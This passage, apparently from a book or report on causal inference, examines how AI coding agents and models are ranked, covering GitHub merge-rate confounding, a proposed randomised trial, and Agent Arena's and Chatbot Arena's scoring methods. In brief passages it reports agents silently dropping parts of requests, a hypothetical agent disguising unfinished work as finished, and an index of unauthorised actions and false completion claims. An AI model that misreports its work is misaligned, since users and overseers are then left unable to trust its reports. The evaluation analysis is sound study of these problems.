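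Yan presents the twelfth setting, simulated trading in Chinese shares, as a way to exclude a hidden common cause of trading strategy and return. The agents traded on historical prices, and an invented formula imitated each agent's effect on the market by moving each opening price by up to 0.1%. The best evaluation model cut the typical error in predicted returns from 3.067 to 0.527, a reduction of 83%, although the paper's text gives 89.4%. The model failed the test for bias in all five repetitions, and Yan accepts that Theorem 4 can't directly supply a bound in this case. Yan's list of future work includes collecting real outcomes, such as deaths, from agents deployed at random.

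## Coding agents ranked by how many of their pull requests are merged

Yan's experiments lacked real outcomes for agents' work. GitHub, where programmers store software projects and work on them together, has hundreds of thousands. But developers chose the agent and the task themselves instead of assigning agents at random, and they often decided whether anyone else would see the result.

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. The project's maintainers can merge it into the project, ask for revisions, close it without merging, or leave it open indefinitely. Several groups of researchers have ranked coding agents by the share of their pull requests that maintainers merge.

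*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the dataset that most of these researchers use. It covers 932,791 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Devin and Cursor. Most studies use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests, opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is roughly a bookmark). The subset lists each pull request's agent, account, outcome, reviews, comments and changed files, and a task type that a language model chose. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) gives the raw merge rates.

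| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 18,004 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 1,005 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 271 | 59.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 2,595 | 53.8% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 2,139 | 43.0% |

Codex leads Copilot by almost 40 points, far too much to be luck in samples of this size.

A merge doesn't prove that the code is good. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged changes that agents had presented as speed-ups. Eighteen achieved the claimed speed-up, three fell short of it, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. The ranking is hard to interpret even for someone who only cares about merges, because several things could affect both which agent a developer uses and whether the pull request is merged.

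### Task type

Maintainers merge some kinds of work much more readily than others. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests and found that maintainers merged 84.0% of those for routine maintenance but 55.4% of those for performance improvements. The agents also did different mixes of work. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's pull requests and 22.3% of Claude Code's.

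When Pinna and colleagues split the results by task type, no agent had the highest merge rate for every type. Codex led on bug fixes (83.0%) and refactoring, Claude Code on documentation (92.3%) and new features (72.6%), and Cursor on tests (77.8%). Claude Code's figures rest on very little data, since it had only 139 pull requests in total. Of 64 comparisons between two agents on the same task type, six were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and five of those concerned bug fixes.

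In the full curated subset, task type explains almost none of the difference in merge rates between agents, even though it looks like a serious confounder. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) lists the number of pull requests and the merge rate for each agent on each type of task, so we can calculate what every agent's merge rate would be on the same mix of tasks. Codex goes from 82.6% to 82.8% and Copilot from 43.0% to 42.8%, and no agent moves by more than about half a percentage point.

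Every agent in the dataset spends most of its time on features and bug fixes, and the agents differ too little in their other work for it to matter much. Codex also leads on eight of the ten task types in the full subset. It narrowly trails Claude Code on build changes, where Claude Code has eight pull requests, and Cursor on automated-testing setup, where Cursor has 16. Pinna and colleagues therefore found no single winner in large part because their sample was narrower.

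Comparing agents within a task type doesn't rule out task difficulty as a confounder. "Bug fix" covers both a typo and a fault that three people have failed to find, and developers might easily give one agent the typos. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that complexity can vary within a task type, and AIDev has no column for complexity.

### The repository

Some projects merge nearly every pull request within minutes, while others take weeks and reject many. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured how much these differences matter for waiting time, the time from when a pull request is opened until someone merges or closes it.

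Russo used a multilevel model. It treats each waiting time (on a logarithmic scale) as the sum of an overall average, the effects of recorded features, an offset shared by every pull request in the repository, and whatever is left over. If the offsets have variance τ² and the leftovers have variance σ², the intraclass correlation is

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

In Russo's example, one repository resolves three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another after 20, 40 and 80 hours. Waits within each repository vary by a factor of four, but the typical waits of the two repositories differ by a factor of twenty, so most of the variance lies between repositories and the ICC is high.

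After adjusting for the agent, the size and type of the change, and the repository's popularity, language, age and size, 39% of the remaining variation in 392 real repositories was between repositories (ICC = 0.39), and 61% was between pull requests in the same repository.

Russo also compared agents' pull requests with people's in 280 repositories. The variance between repositories was 1.09 for agents and 0.62 for people, a ratio of 1.76 (95% interval 1.41 to 2.18). Where waits run to several hours, a repository one standard deviation slower than average keeps an agent's pull request waiting about 2.8 times as long as the average repository does, and a person's about 2.2 times as long.

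These figures measure waiting time, and a slow project could still merge every pull request eventually. Russo's model for rejection gives an ICC of 0.26, which can't be compared directly with 0.39 because it is on a different scale. Repositories differ more in how often they reject agents' pull requests than in how often they reject people's, with a variance ratio of 2.39.

Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 performance fixes by agents and found that the merge rate rose from 33% to 84% as the share of other agent pull requests that the repository had previously merged increased. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that sets up servers and networks. On most kinds of change, agents that identified themselves had merge rates 6.1 to 12.2 percentage points lower than people in the same repositories. But agents that didn't identify themselves had a merge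 rate 1.6 points higher than people across all repositories, apparently because they worked mostly in repositories that also merge a lot of human work.

The repository clearly affects the score, and it is also closely tied to the choice of agent. Of Russo's 392 repositories, 285 had pull requests from only one of the five agents. If a project has only used Codex, nobody knows how Copilot would have done there, so positivity fails just as it did when agent A worked only in repositories with tests. The other 107 allow comparisons within a repository, but they are unusual projects, and their developers may well give different agents different work.

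### The developer who picks the agent

The person who picks the agent usually writes its instructions too, and often merges the result. An expert who likes Codex would raise Codex's merge rate even if Codex were no better than the alternatives.

AIDev has little information about the people who launch the agents. Its user table contains only a login, a follower count and the date the account was created. GitHub also shows whether an account belongs to an owner, a past contributor or an outsider. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the developer's own account, but Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so Russo had to infer who launched those two from issue assignments and co-author credits. Russo could not identify the launcher for 81% of Devin's pull requests. Where Russo could, adjusting for the launcher's standing removed about a tenth of the variation between repositories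 in rejection and hardly any of the variation in waiting time.

A developer's standing in a project is a poor proxy for skill, and the dataset doesn't record how clear the instructions were or why the developer chose that agent. The developer often also decides whether the pull request is merged. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the account that submitted a pull request also merged it in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones.

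The record of who opened a pull request can be wrong. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where one lead account opened 428 of the 786 merged pull requests with no sign of an agent. Transcripts were available for 342 of the 428, and they show that an agent's session opened 330. AIDev identifies agents by branch names, bot accounts and standard phrases, so it would probably count most of those pull requests as human work.

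### Work that never becomes a pull request

The most important difference between Codex and Copilot may be when their work becomes public. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how a maintainer assigns Copilot an issue (a bug report or request) and Copilot opens the pull request itself. According to Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild*, a live tracker of agents' pull requests, Copilot opens draft pull requests without anyone's approval, whereas Codex opens one only after a person has approved the work. A developer who dislikes what Codex produces can ask for another version or give up, and GitHub will have no record of the attempt.

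This could produce the whole 40-point gap. Suppose Copilot and Codex are equally good, and each attempts 100 tasks and produces 43 changes that maintainers would merge. Copilot opens a pull request for every attempt and scores 43%. Codex's users review its work first and discard 48 of the 57 bad attempts, so Codex opens 52 pull requests and scores 83%. Nobody can use AIDev to check how close this example is to the truth, because the dataset leaves out attempts discarded before a pull request is opened.

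This selection happens after the agent is assigned, like dropping the runs that agent B didn't finish, so it would bias the comparison even if agents had been assigned at random.

Review records fit this explanation. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that half of Codex's resolved pull requests were decided in under an hour, compared with 13 hours for Copilot's. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues inspected 717 pull requests by hand. Reviewers gave feedback that led to revisions, or made changes themselves, in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from Copilot but only 1 of 167 from Codex. Presumably some Codex users had already reviewed the code privately, but the records would look the same if developers merged Codex's work without reading it.

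Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected pull requests and found that 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, 31.2% had process-related causes (duplicates, abandoned work, tests of the system) and 33.1% had no visible reason. The agent clearly failed in 48% of Codex's rejected pull requests but only 24% of Devin's. An unmerged pull request is therefore stronger evidence against Codex than against Devin, but a merge rate counts both the same.

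Filtering can make a comparison worse. Pinna and colleagues wanted to include only pull requests that had been properly evaluated, so they required a comment or review from someone other than the creator, as well as a final decision and a permissive licence. These filters kept 44% of Copilot's pull requests but only 9% of Codex's, and Codex's lead over Copilot shrank from 40 points to 10. The smaller lead isn't necessarily more accurate. A pull request may attract comments because something is wrong with it, and the few Codex pull requests that anyone discussed are probably not typical.

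A buyer might reasonably treat Codex's approval step as part of the product. In that case, the score should be the share of tasks that end in a merged change, along with the time people spent checking, because the share of pull requests that maintainers merge measures neither.

### Human co-authors who seem to do harm

In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same 33,596 pull requests to ask whether human involvement helps. They compared pull requests with and without a human co-author, so the agent is now a possible common cause. They counted a pull request as co-authored if any of its commits (saved sets of changes) had a "Co-Authored-By" line.

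Maintainers merged 53.8% of the 10,764 co-authored pull requests and 79.8% of the 22,832 others. The results within each agent look very different from this overall gap of 26.0 points, which on its own suggests that people should not co-author agents' pull requests.

| Agent | Share co-authored | Merge rate with co-author | Merge rate without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% | −4.4 |
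| Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | +41.2 |
| Cursor | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% | +3.7 |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% | +33.5 |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% | +5.1 |

This is Simpson's paradox again, or close to it, since in the strict version every row would reverse and the Codex row doesn't. Codex supplied about 94% of the pull requests without a co-author, while Copilot and Devin supplied about 84% of those with one, so the pooled comparison was mostly between Codex and two agents with low merge rates.

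Copilot's and Devin's pull requests were merged much more often when they had a human co-author, and both differences are highly significant. Yu and colleagues then looked only at cases where the same agent had worked in the same repository both with and without a co-author. Devin's 33.5-point difference fell to 1.6 points (p = 0.73), so it had come almost entirely from differences between repositories. Copilot's barely changed, at 36.2 points.

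Copilot's pull requests without a co-author were mostly unfinished. They typically had one commit, compared with four for co-authored ones, and 54.5% had "[WIP]" (work in progress) in the title. Adjusting for the number of commits reduced Copilot's advantage to 24.4 points. When Yu and colleagues kept only pull requests with more than one commit, the advantage fell to 4.8 points (p = 0.59).

That last test was weak. Only 38 of Copilot's pull requests had several commits and no co-author, so an effect had to be about 22 points or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result of 4.8 points is compatible with no effect and with a benefit of around 20 points.

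Controlling for the number of commits also has a problem that more data wouldn't solve. Someone who helps an agent often adds a commit, so the number of commits is partly a result of the help, and the back-door criterion rules out adjusting for it. If human help turns abandoned one-commit drafts into finished work, removing one-commit drafts hides that benefit. If people instead only add their names to drafts that were already going well, the control removes a real bias. The records don't show whether the help or the progress came first.

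In *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) repeated the analysis on 71,677 pull requests from six agents, up to October 2025. The pooled gap was −21.8 points with Codex included and +23.7 without it. Copilot's advantage among pull requests with several commits disappeared (−1.1 points, p = 0.78).

They also tried a more elaborate adjustment that combines a model of which pull requests have a co-author with a model of which ones succeed. It gave −1.3, +1.1 or +1.7 points, depending on how strictly they excluded pull requests that were almost certain to have or to lack a co-author. All three intervals included zero. Even the mildest exclusion removed about half the data, because Codex almost never credits a co-author and Copilot nearly always does.

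Adjusting for the agent reversed the answer, adjusting for the repository eliminated Devin's advantage, and adjusting for commits eliminated most of Copilot's. Someone who stopped after the first adjustment would have had a large effect, a tiny p-value and a plausible explanation in Simpson's paradox. Nothing in the data shows that three adjustments are enough. In the follow-up, Yu and colleagues list task difficulty, the initial quality of the code, the developer's expertise and the project's governance as causes they couldn't measure, and these could also affect the ranking of agents.

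### Rankings from other samples

If merge rates mainly reflected the agents, we would expect roughly the same ranking in every sample. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) gives an earlier ranking, based on 7,122 pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers Python repositories up to November 2025 and adjusts for the repository. The table compares their results with others, in percentages.

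| Source and sample | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor | Devin | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 500+ stars, to June 2025 | 65.3 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 48.9 | 38.2 |
| Ehsani and colleagues, 100+ stars, to July 2025 | 82.6 | 59.0 | 65.2 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
| Pinna and colleagues, with outside comment or review | 77.9 | 71.9 | 74.5 | 61.6 | 68.0 |
| Peralta and colleagues, 500+ stars, human-reviewed | 71.0 | 61.0 | 71.4 | 53.6 | 58.7 |
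| Yu and colleagues, follow-up, to October 2025 | 82.9 | 65.4 | 52.4 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, Python, adjusted | 73.5 | 84.3 | 63.9 | 43.0 | 59.6 |
| Logicstar, all public GitHub, May 2026 | 93.4 | 87.3 | 83.7 | 74.1 | 77.4 |

Codex usually comes first, but the order of the others varies a lot between samples. Cursor ranges from first to fourth. Copilot is last in three samples and ahead of Devin in the other four.

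The rankings differ partly because merge rates are calculated differently. Logicstar divides merged pull requests by closed ones, whereas Ehsani and colleagues also include open ones in the denominator, which lowers the score of any agent with many unresolved drafts. *aavetis/PRarena* (Willison, 2025) describes a tracker that publishes separate success rates for all pull requests and for those marked ready. In Willison's own count across public GitHub in October 2025, Claude Code and Codex tied at 84.2%, though the search missed much of Claude Code's work.

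The agents' pull requests also come from different periods. AIDev includes Devin's from December 2024 onward but Codex's only from May 2025. When Pinna and colleagues restricted their sample to the 11 weeks that all five agents shared, Devin's merge rate rose from 61.6% to 68.0%, level with Copilot's. A longer period may also include several versions of an agent under one name. All but one of these samples end in 2025, so they are weak evidence about the agents on sale at the end of 2026.

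Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' ranking is an exception, because the adjustment seems to have changed the winner. They used a mixed model which, like Russo's, gives each repository its own offset. In the raw counts for repositories with at least two agent pull requests, Codex had 90.7% of its pull requests merged and Claude Code had 79.1%. The model's estimates are 73.5% for Codex and 84.3% for Claude Code. This is probably because the raw rate gives the most weight to the repositories with the most pull requests, while the model estimates the chance of a merge in an average repository. If a few busy projects merge nearly everything Codex writes, they will raise its raw rate more than the model's estimate.

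I wouldn't be right to call Claude Code the true winner on this evidence, and neither would anyone else.

The difference from Codex is not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and Claude Code's figure is based on 191 pull requests in 22 repositories. The model also assumes that a repository's offset is unrelated to which agent its developers use. If developers on projects that merge pull requests readily tend to use a particular agent, that assumption is false and some of the confounding remains.

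### An experiment with willing repositories

Yu and colleagues conclude that establishing the effect of co-authorship would take a randomised experiment. Ranking the agents would take one too, but it wouldn't need new technology. Willing maintainers would mark issues as suitable before knowing which agent would get them. A program would then choose an agent for each issue at random, separately within each repository (Agent Arena, by contrast, assigns agents to users at random). Issue difficulty, maintainer strictness and developer skill would not affect which agent was chosen.

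The experimenters would have to count every assigned issue, including those where the agent produced nothing or the developer threw its work away. They could score each issue by whether the agent's change was in the project 30 days later. In the example where Codex's users discard 48 attempts, both agents would then score 43%. The experimenters should also record how long people spent on each issue, since an agent could score well only because developers had to fix its work.

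Maintainers may favour an agent they like, so all the agents should open pull requests from the same neutral account, without their usual signatures. One agent's bug can also spoil another's task, so the issues should concern separate parts of the code, or the program should assign agents to whole repositories for a week at a time. Giving every issue to both agents would avoid differences in difficulty, but maintainers will normally merge only one solution, so one agent's success would make the other fail.

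The results would apply to the versions tested and to the kind of project that volunteers. If the program assigned issues individually, it would need about 390 per agent to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between merge rates of 50% and 60%. A hundred repositories with eight issues each would be enough to compare two agents.

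## Agent Arena, which assigns agents to users at random

Agent Arena is a public ranking of AI models that works much like the experiment proposed for GitHub, except that users bring their own tasks. The company behind it, Arena, runs a website where people can use a feature called Agent Mode to have an AI agent write code, research a question or produce a document. Arena picks a model at random at the start of each session and doesn't reveal its name to the user, even afterwards.

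Arena launched the ranking in June 2026 with one week of data, covering 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Code writing was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks, followed by research, planning, and image or video work at 10 to 11% each. Of the 18 models, GPT 5.5 (High) scored highest at +10.7%, where zero is the average model, and Grok 4.3 scored lowest at −25.1%. By 13 August, Arena (2026) listed 49 models and about 1.8 million sessions.

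### What the draw removes

On GitHub, an expert who likes Codex can raise its merge rate just by using it. In Agent Mode, the same expert is as likely to get a given model as anyone else, including a student in a hurry or somebody who only wants to see the agent fail. Skill, task difficulty and motive can't affect which model a user gets, so on average they don't favour any model, and Arena doesn't have to measure them.

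The groups will still differ slightly by chance. If the launch week's sessions had been split evenly, each of the 18 models would have had about 7,100. If half of all sessions were hard, the share of hard sessions would typically differ between two models by about 0.8 percentage points. With the 40-point penalty for hard tasks in the earlier example, that difference would shift the comparison by about a third of a point.

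Switching models during a session weakens this protection. Arena says the system may switch to a different model when a response is likely to fail and break the session, so that the user can continue. If a model breaks down in 10% of its sessions and its replacements complete 60% of those, crediting the original model with the completions would add 6 percentage points to its score. Dropping the sessions in which it broke down would also inflate its score. To measure the model alone, Arena would have to count each session that a replacement completes as a failure of the model it assigned first.

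### How the score works

The score is an estimate of what Arena calls a treatment effect. If Y(t) is a session's potential outcome with model t, the effect of model t is

τ(t) = E[ Y(t) − Y ]

where Y is the result with a model drawn from a fixed baseline, normally one that gives every model the same chance. So τ(t) compares using model t every time with picking a model blindly.

Because the draw is random, the average result of the sessions that got model t estimates the average of Y(t).

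The actual draws needn't be even. Arena therefore gives each session the weight w = q/p, where p is the probability with which the system drew that session's model and q is the probability under the baseline. The estimate is

τ̂(t) = (sum of wY over sessions with model t) / (sum of w over those sessions) − (sum of wY over all sessions) / (sum of w over all sessions)

The estimator is "self-normalised" because it divides by the sum of the weights instead of the expected number of sessions. A model's average therefore doesn't rise just because the model happened to come up in more sessions than expected.

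Here is an invented example with three models and 1,000 sessions, where q is one third.

| Model | Chance of being drawn | Successes | Weight per session | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 420 of 600 (70%) | 0.56 | 333 |
| B | 30% | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.11 | 333 |
| C | 10% | 50 of 100 (50%) | 3.33 | 333 |

The plain average over all sessions is 65%, because A handled most of them. The weighted average is 60%, which gives scores of +10 for A, 0 for B and −10 for C. Without weights, the scores would be +5, −5 and −15. In this example, the weights raise every score by 5 points and leave the order unchanged. They also make the average noisier, because one session with C counts as much as six with A.

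### New models and changing traffic

The weights matter much more when the probabilities change over time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explains that new and leading models may come up more often than others in the older arenas. Suppose A is a newer model that the system draws rarely in the first week and often in the second, when users happen to bring harder work. As before, A is 5 points better than B on every kind of task.

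| Model | Week 1, easier work | Week 2, harder work | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 of 200 (80%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 56% | 65% |
| B | 600 of 800 (75%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 69% | 60% |

Although each draw was random, the pooled comparison is still wrong by 18 points because the week is a common cause, affecting both the chance of getting A and the chance of success. Unlike the company with the unlabelled log, Arena has the probability used for every draw. Weighting A's first-week sessions by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and its second-week sessions by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 makes each week count equally and restores the 5-point lead.

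Weighting can't correct the comparison if A didn't exist in the first week. A had zero probability of being assigned that week, so positivity fails. B's weighted average over both weeks is 60%, while A has data only from the hard week, when it scored 50%, so A seems 10 points worse.

Arena weights sessions by age, so recent ones count more. This helps but may not be enough. If last week's sessions count half as much as this week's, B's average falls to 55%, but A still trails by 5 points. The safe method is to compare two models only over periods when the system could have drawn either.

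Agent Mode's traffic can change for many reasons. In August 2026 Arena announced that users could work on code from their GitHub accounts, and in October that they could connect Gmail, calendars and other everyday tools. Both changes probably brought in new kinds of work, and a model taken off the site in July would have received none of that work.

### Only the main model was random

Arena's method allows for randomising the harness as well as the model. The system would draw each component independently, and a session's weight would be the product of the separate ratios. For example, with four models, two sets of instructions and an even baseline, a session whose model had a 40% chance of being drawn and whose instructions had a 50% chance would get a weight of (0.25/0.4) × (0.5/0.5) = 0.625.

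The draws have to be independent. If one model always ran with one harness, this would be the S := E problem again.

At launch, Arena varied only the orchestrator, which is the main model that decides which tools to call. The ranking therefore describes models inside Arena's harness, while a buyer of Claude Code or Codex gets a different harness. Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness in September 2026 and found that the harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar. Randomising harnesses would show which one works best on average, though an average can hide that a model does well with one harness and badly with another.

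### Five signals, and what has to happen before they count

Arena calculates a score like τ̂ for each of several signals, then averages the scores with equal weight. The five launch signals differ in whether something has to happen in the session before they can measure anything, and this difference matters a great deal for a randomised comparison.

| Signal at launch | What it measured | What had to happen first | Later in 2026 |
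|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last press of "approve" or "disapprove" on a task | A button press | Renamed Task Completion |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether written praise outnumbers complaints | A comment | Same definition |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after a correction | A correction | Redefined on 30 September |
| Bash recovery | How many commands it takes to recover from a failed one | An error by the agent | Redefined on 12 October |
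| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Nothing | Retired on 18 November |

(Bash is a program for running typed commands, and agents use it to test code and handle files.)

The methodology update of 18 November, which Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* reproduces, introduced an overall Agent Arena Index covering more than 10.9 million sessions. It also added six narrower indexes for agentic work, coding, chat, task outcomes, tool use and steering. Arena retired the tool hallucination signal because the leading models now rarely make that mistake. This was reasonable, but tool hallucination was the only signal that didn't depend on some earlier event.

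The update also anchored the scores to a set of established models. Before that, every score was relative to the current average. If a fourth model with a success rate of 80% had joined A, B and C in the first table, the average would have risen from 60% to 65%, and A's score would have dropped from +10 to +5 even though its success rate had stayed the same.

Scores on the new scale run to well over 1,000 points. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) scored 1,487, 107 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (Max). On task completion alone, however, it led Opus by only 4 points and was 8 behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max). Most of its lead over Opus in the index must therefore come from the other signals, so we need to know how far we can trust them.

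### Users who don't press the button

The draw doesn't make the sessions in which users press a button comparable, because the model may influence who presses it.

Suppose agent A completes 700 of 1,000 sessions and agent B completes 650. Suppose also that 10% of satisfied users press "approve" and 30% of dissatisfied users press "disapprove". A then gets 70 approvals and 90 disapprovals, so its score, the share of votes that are approvals, is 44%. B gets 65 approvals and 105 disapprovals, for a score of 38%. Both scores are far below the completion rates of 70% and 65% because dissatisfied users vote more often, but A still scores higher than B.

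Now suppose B is good at making unfinished work look finished, so that when it fails, only 10% of users press "disapprove". B now gets 65 approvals and 35 disapprovals, for a score of 65%, which is 21 points higher than A's.

In requests with several parts, Arena found that agents left a part incomplete 34% of the time and silently dropped one 8% of the time. A user who doesn't notice the missing part has no reason to complain. If some models silently drop parts more often than others, both the buttons and the written comments will favour them.

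Arena could instead count approvals per assigned session, including the sessions where nobody pressed anything. A would get 7.0% and B 6.5%, which is the right order. Because sessions are assigned at random, this is an unbiased comparison of how often each model gets an approval, although a model could still raise its figure by asking for one. Without further assumptions, we can learn very little about real success from these data. A's users pressed a button in 160 sessions, so its true success rate could be anything from 7% (if all the users who pressed nothing were unhappy) to 91% (if they were all happy).

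### How a better agent can look worse at recovery

Comparing how well agents recover from errors has a similar problem, because each agent's own errors determine which cases are counted. In a hypothetical example, each agent runs 1,000 commands, 800 routine and 200 hard. A never fails on a routine command. For simplicity, an agent counts as recovering if its next command fixes the problem.

| | A | B |
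|---|---|---|
| Routine commands that fail | 0 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Hard commands that fail | 50 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Recoveries from routine failures | – | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Recoveries from hard failures | 25 of 50 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All recoveries | 25 of 50 (50%) | 112 of 180 (62%) |
| Failures not fixed at once | 25 | 68 |

B has a higher recovery rate than A, 62% to 50%, even though it fails more than three times as often and leaves more problems unresolved. Most of its recoveries are from simple mistakes that A didn't make.

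A is ahead again when we compare only hard commands, but that comparison isn't quite fair either, because the 50 hard commands that A fails are probably harder than the 100 that B fails. A fair test of recovery would use commands that both agents would fail, but we can't identify those because each session shows only one agent's failures.

Arena noticed both problems. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the old steerability score gave a model that made more mistakes more chances to pass, and gave no credit to one that got things right the first time. A model that needed ten corrections and handled eight of them well would score 80%, while one that needed a single correction and handled it badly would score zero. Since 30 September the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge. Since 12 October the bash signal, now called Bash Reliability, has measured failures per command.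 In the table that gives 5% for A and 18% for B.

These are improvements, but the agent still affects the denominator, because it chooses how many commands to run. If B ran 4,000 more trivial commands, such as listing the files in a folder, its failure rate would fall to 180 in 5,000, or 3.6%, and it would rank above A. The agent also partly decides whether to use bash at all, and only 41.1% of sessions in the launch week used it.

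### Scoring every session

The general solution is to choose an outcome that can be measured in every assigned session, and to count every session. Arena has applied this most fully in its Alignment Index, a separate ranking of agents by how often they take unauthorised actions, wrongly attribute choices to the user, or falsely claim to have finished. The original version relied on users' objections to identify these failures. According to Releasebot, on 17 November Arena began reviewing every sampled session in full, using language models from several companies as judges and flagging a failure only when most of them agreed.

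Most models' failure rates went up, as we would expect if users had been missing failures, but the rankings stayed broadly the same. This is mildly reassuring about the other signals, since it suggests that users overlook different models' failures at roughly similar rates. However, Arena changed the judges and the definitions at the same time, and pretending to have finished a task is different from doing mediocre work.

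Automatic judges are biased too. Arena reported in September 2026 that language models preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. This is a good reason to use judges from several companies. Another option is to ask a random sample of users for a verdict and follow up with those who don't answer. This would be slow and annoy people, but it would help show what the silent users think.

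For coding work, Arena could also measure an outcome outside the chat. When a user connects a GitHub repository, Arena's agent delivers its work by opening a pull request. As in the trial proposed for GitHub, Arena could score every assigned session by whether its changes are still in the project a month later, although the projects would all belong to Arena's users.

### The older arena and its pairwise votes

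Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, which *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) traces to UC Berkeley. A user types a prompt, two randomly chosen anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Even a single vote compares the models on equal terms, because both answer the same prompt from the same person. In Agent Mode, the comparison is on equal terms only when averaged over many sessions.

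The Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. On Arena's scale, the chance that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The model accounts for the strength of each opponent, which a simple win rate would not.

Pairing is harder with agents, because they change files and websites as they work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave both agents copies of the same computer environment in *Computer Agent Arena*, a platform separate from Agent Arena, and collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents. The ranking reversed some of the results of fixed benchmarks. The method suits cases where a user can give two agents the same task and compare the results, but few people will supervise two agents through a long job.

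Random pairing also leaves some biases in the votes. In 2026 Arena turned 10% of ordinary chats, in which users had chosen the model themselves, into votes between two random models. Arena reported that the model on the left had an advantage, and so did any model made by the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. A popular company's models would benefit from the second bias more often, even when models are drawn at random. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from the ratings.

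### Publishing the best of 27 variants

A developer can also gain an advantage after users have voted. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

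The highest of several private scores is biased upward, even if each score is unbiased. If the variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of s, the highest score will on average be too high by about 0.56s for two variants, 1.5s for ten and 2.0s for 27. Random pairing can't prevent this, because the choice comes after the voting.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. The 17-point gap is indeed only about 1.1 times its standard error, but that doesn't refute the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from this kind of luck.

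Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so part of it is probably real. Arena points out that if a company picks a variant that really is better and then releases it, the public gets a better model. That part of the score reflects a real improvement, but the comparison is still uneven if a rival has submitted only one version.

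The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points with 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points with 20 variants in another. These figures can't both come from the same curve. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

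The number of votes explains much of this disagreement. Arena's 11 points imply a standard error of about 5 points per variant. The identical copies had standard errors of about 11 points, and with that much noise the best of 27 equal variants would score about 22 points too high. An error of that size would raise the predicted win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 53%. That difference is small for a user, but it can move a model several places up a crowded leaderboard.

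New votes after a model's release reduce the part of its score that came from luck. If luck added 11 points to a score based on 3,000 votes before release, another 2,000 votes would reduce the excess to 6.6 points, and discarding the earlier votes would remove it. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena marks scores from before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies can still test multiple variants and see the results privately, whereas Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. The same issue could arise in Agent Arena, since one of the sample sessions in Arena's launch post came from an "anonymous model".

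### Whose work the ranking describes

The random assignment supports conclusions about the people who use Arena and the work they bring. They are willing to give a job to a model they can't choose or identify, which probably rules out most confidential company work. Arena reports that in their opening messages, 45% asked for a finished product and another 14% let the agent run on its own. A professional who checks each step might find a different model more useful.

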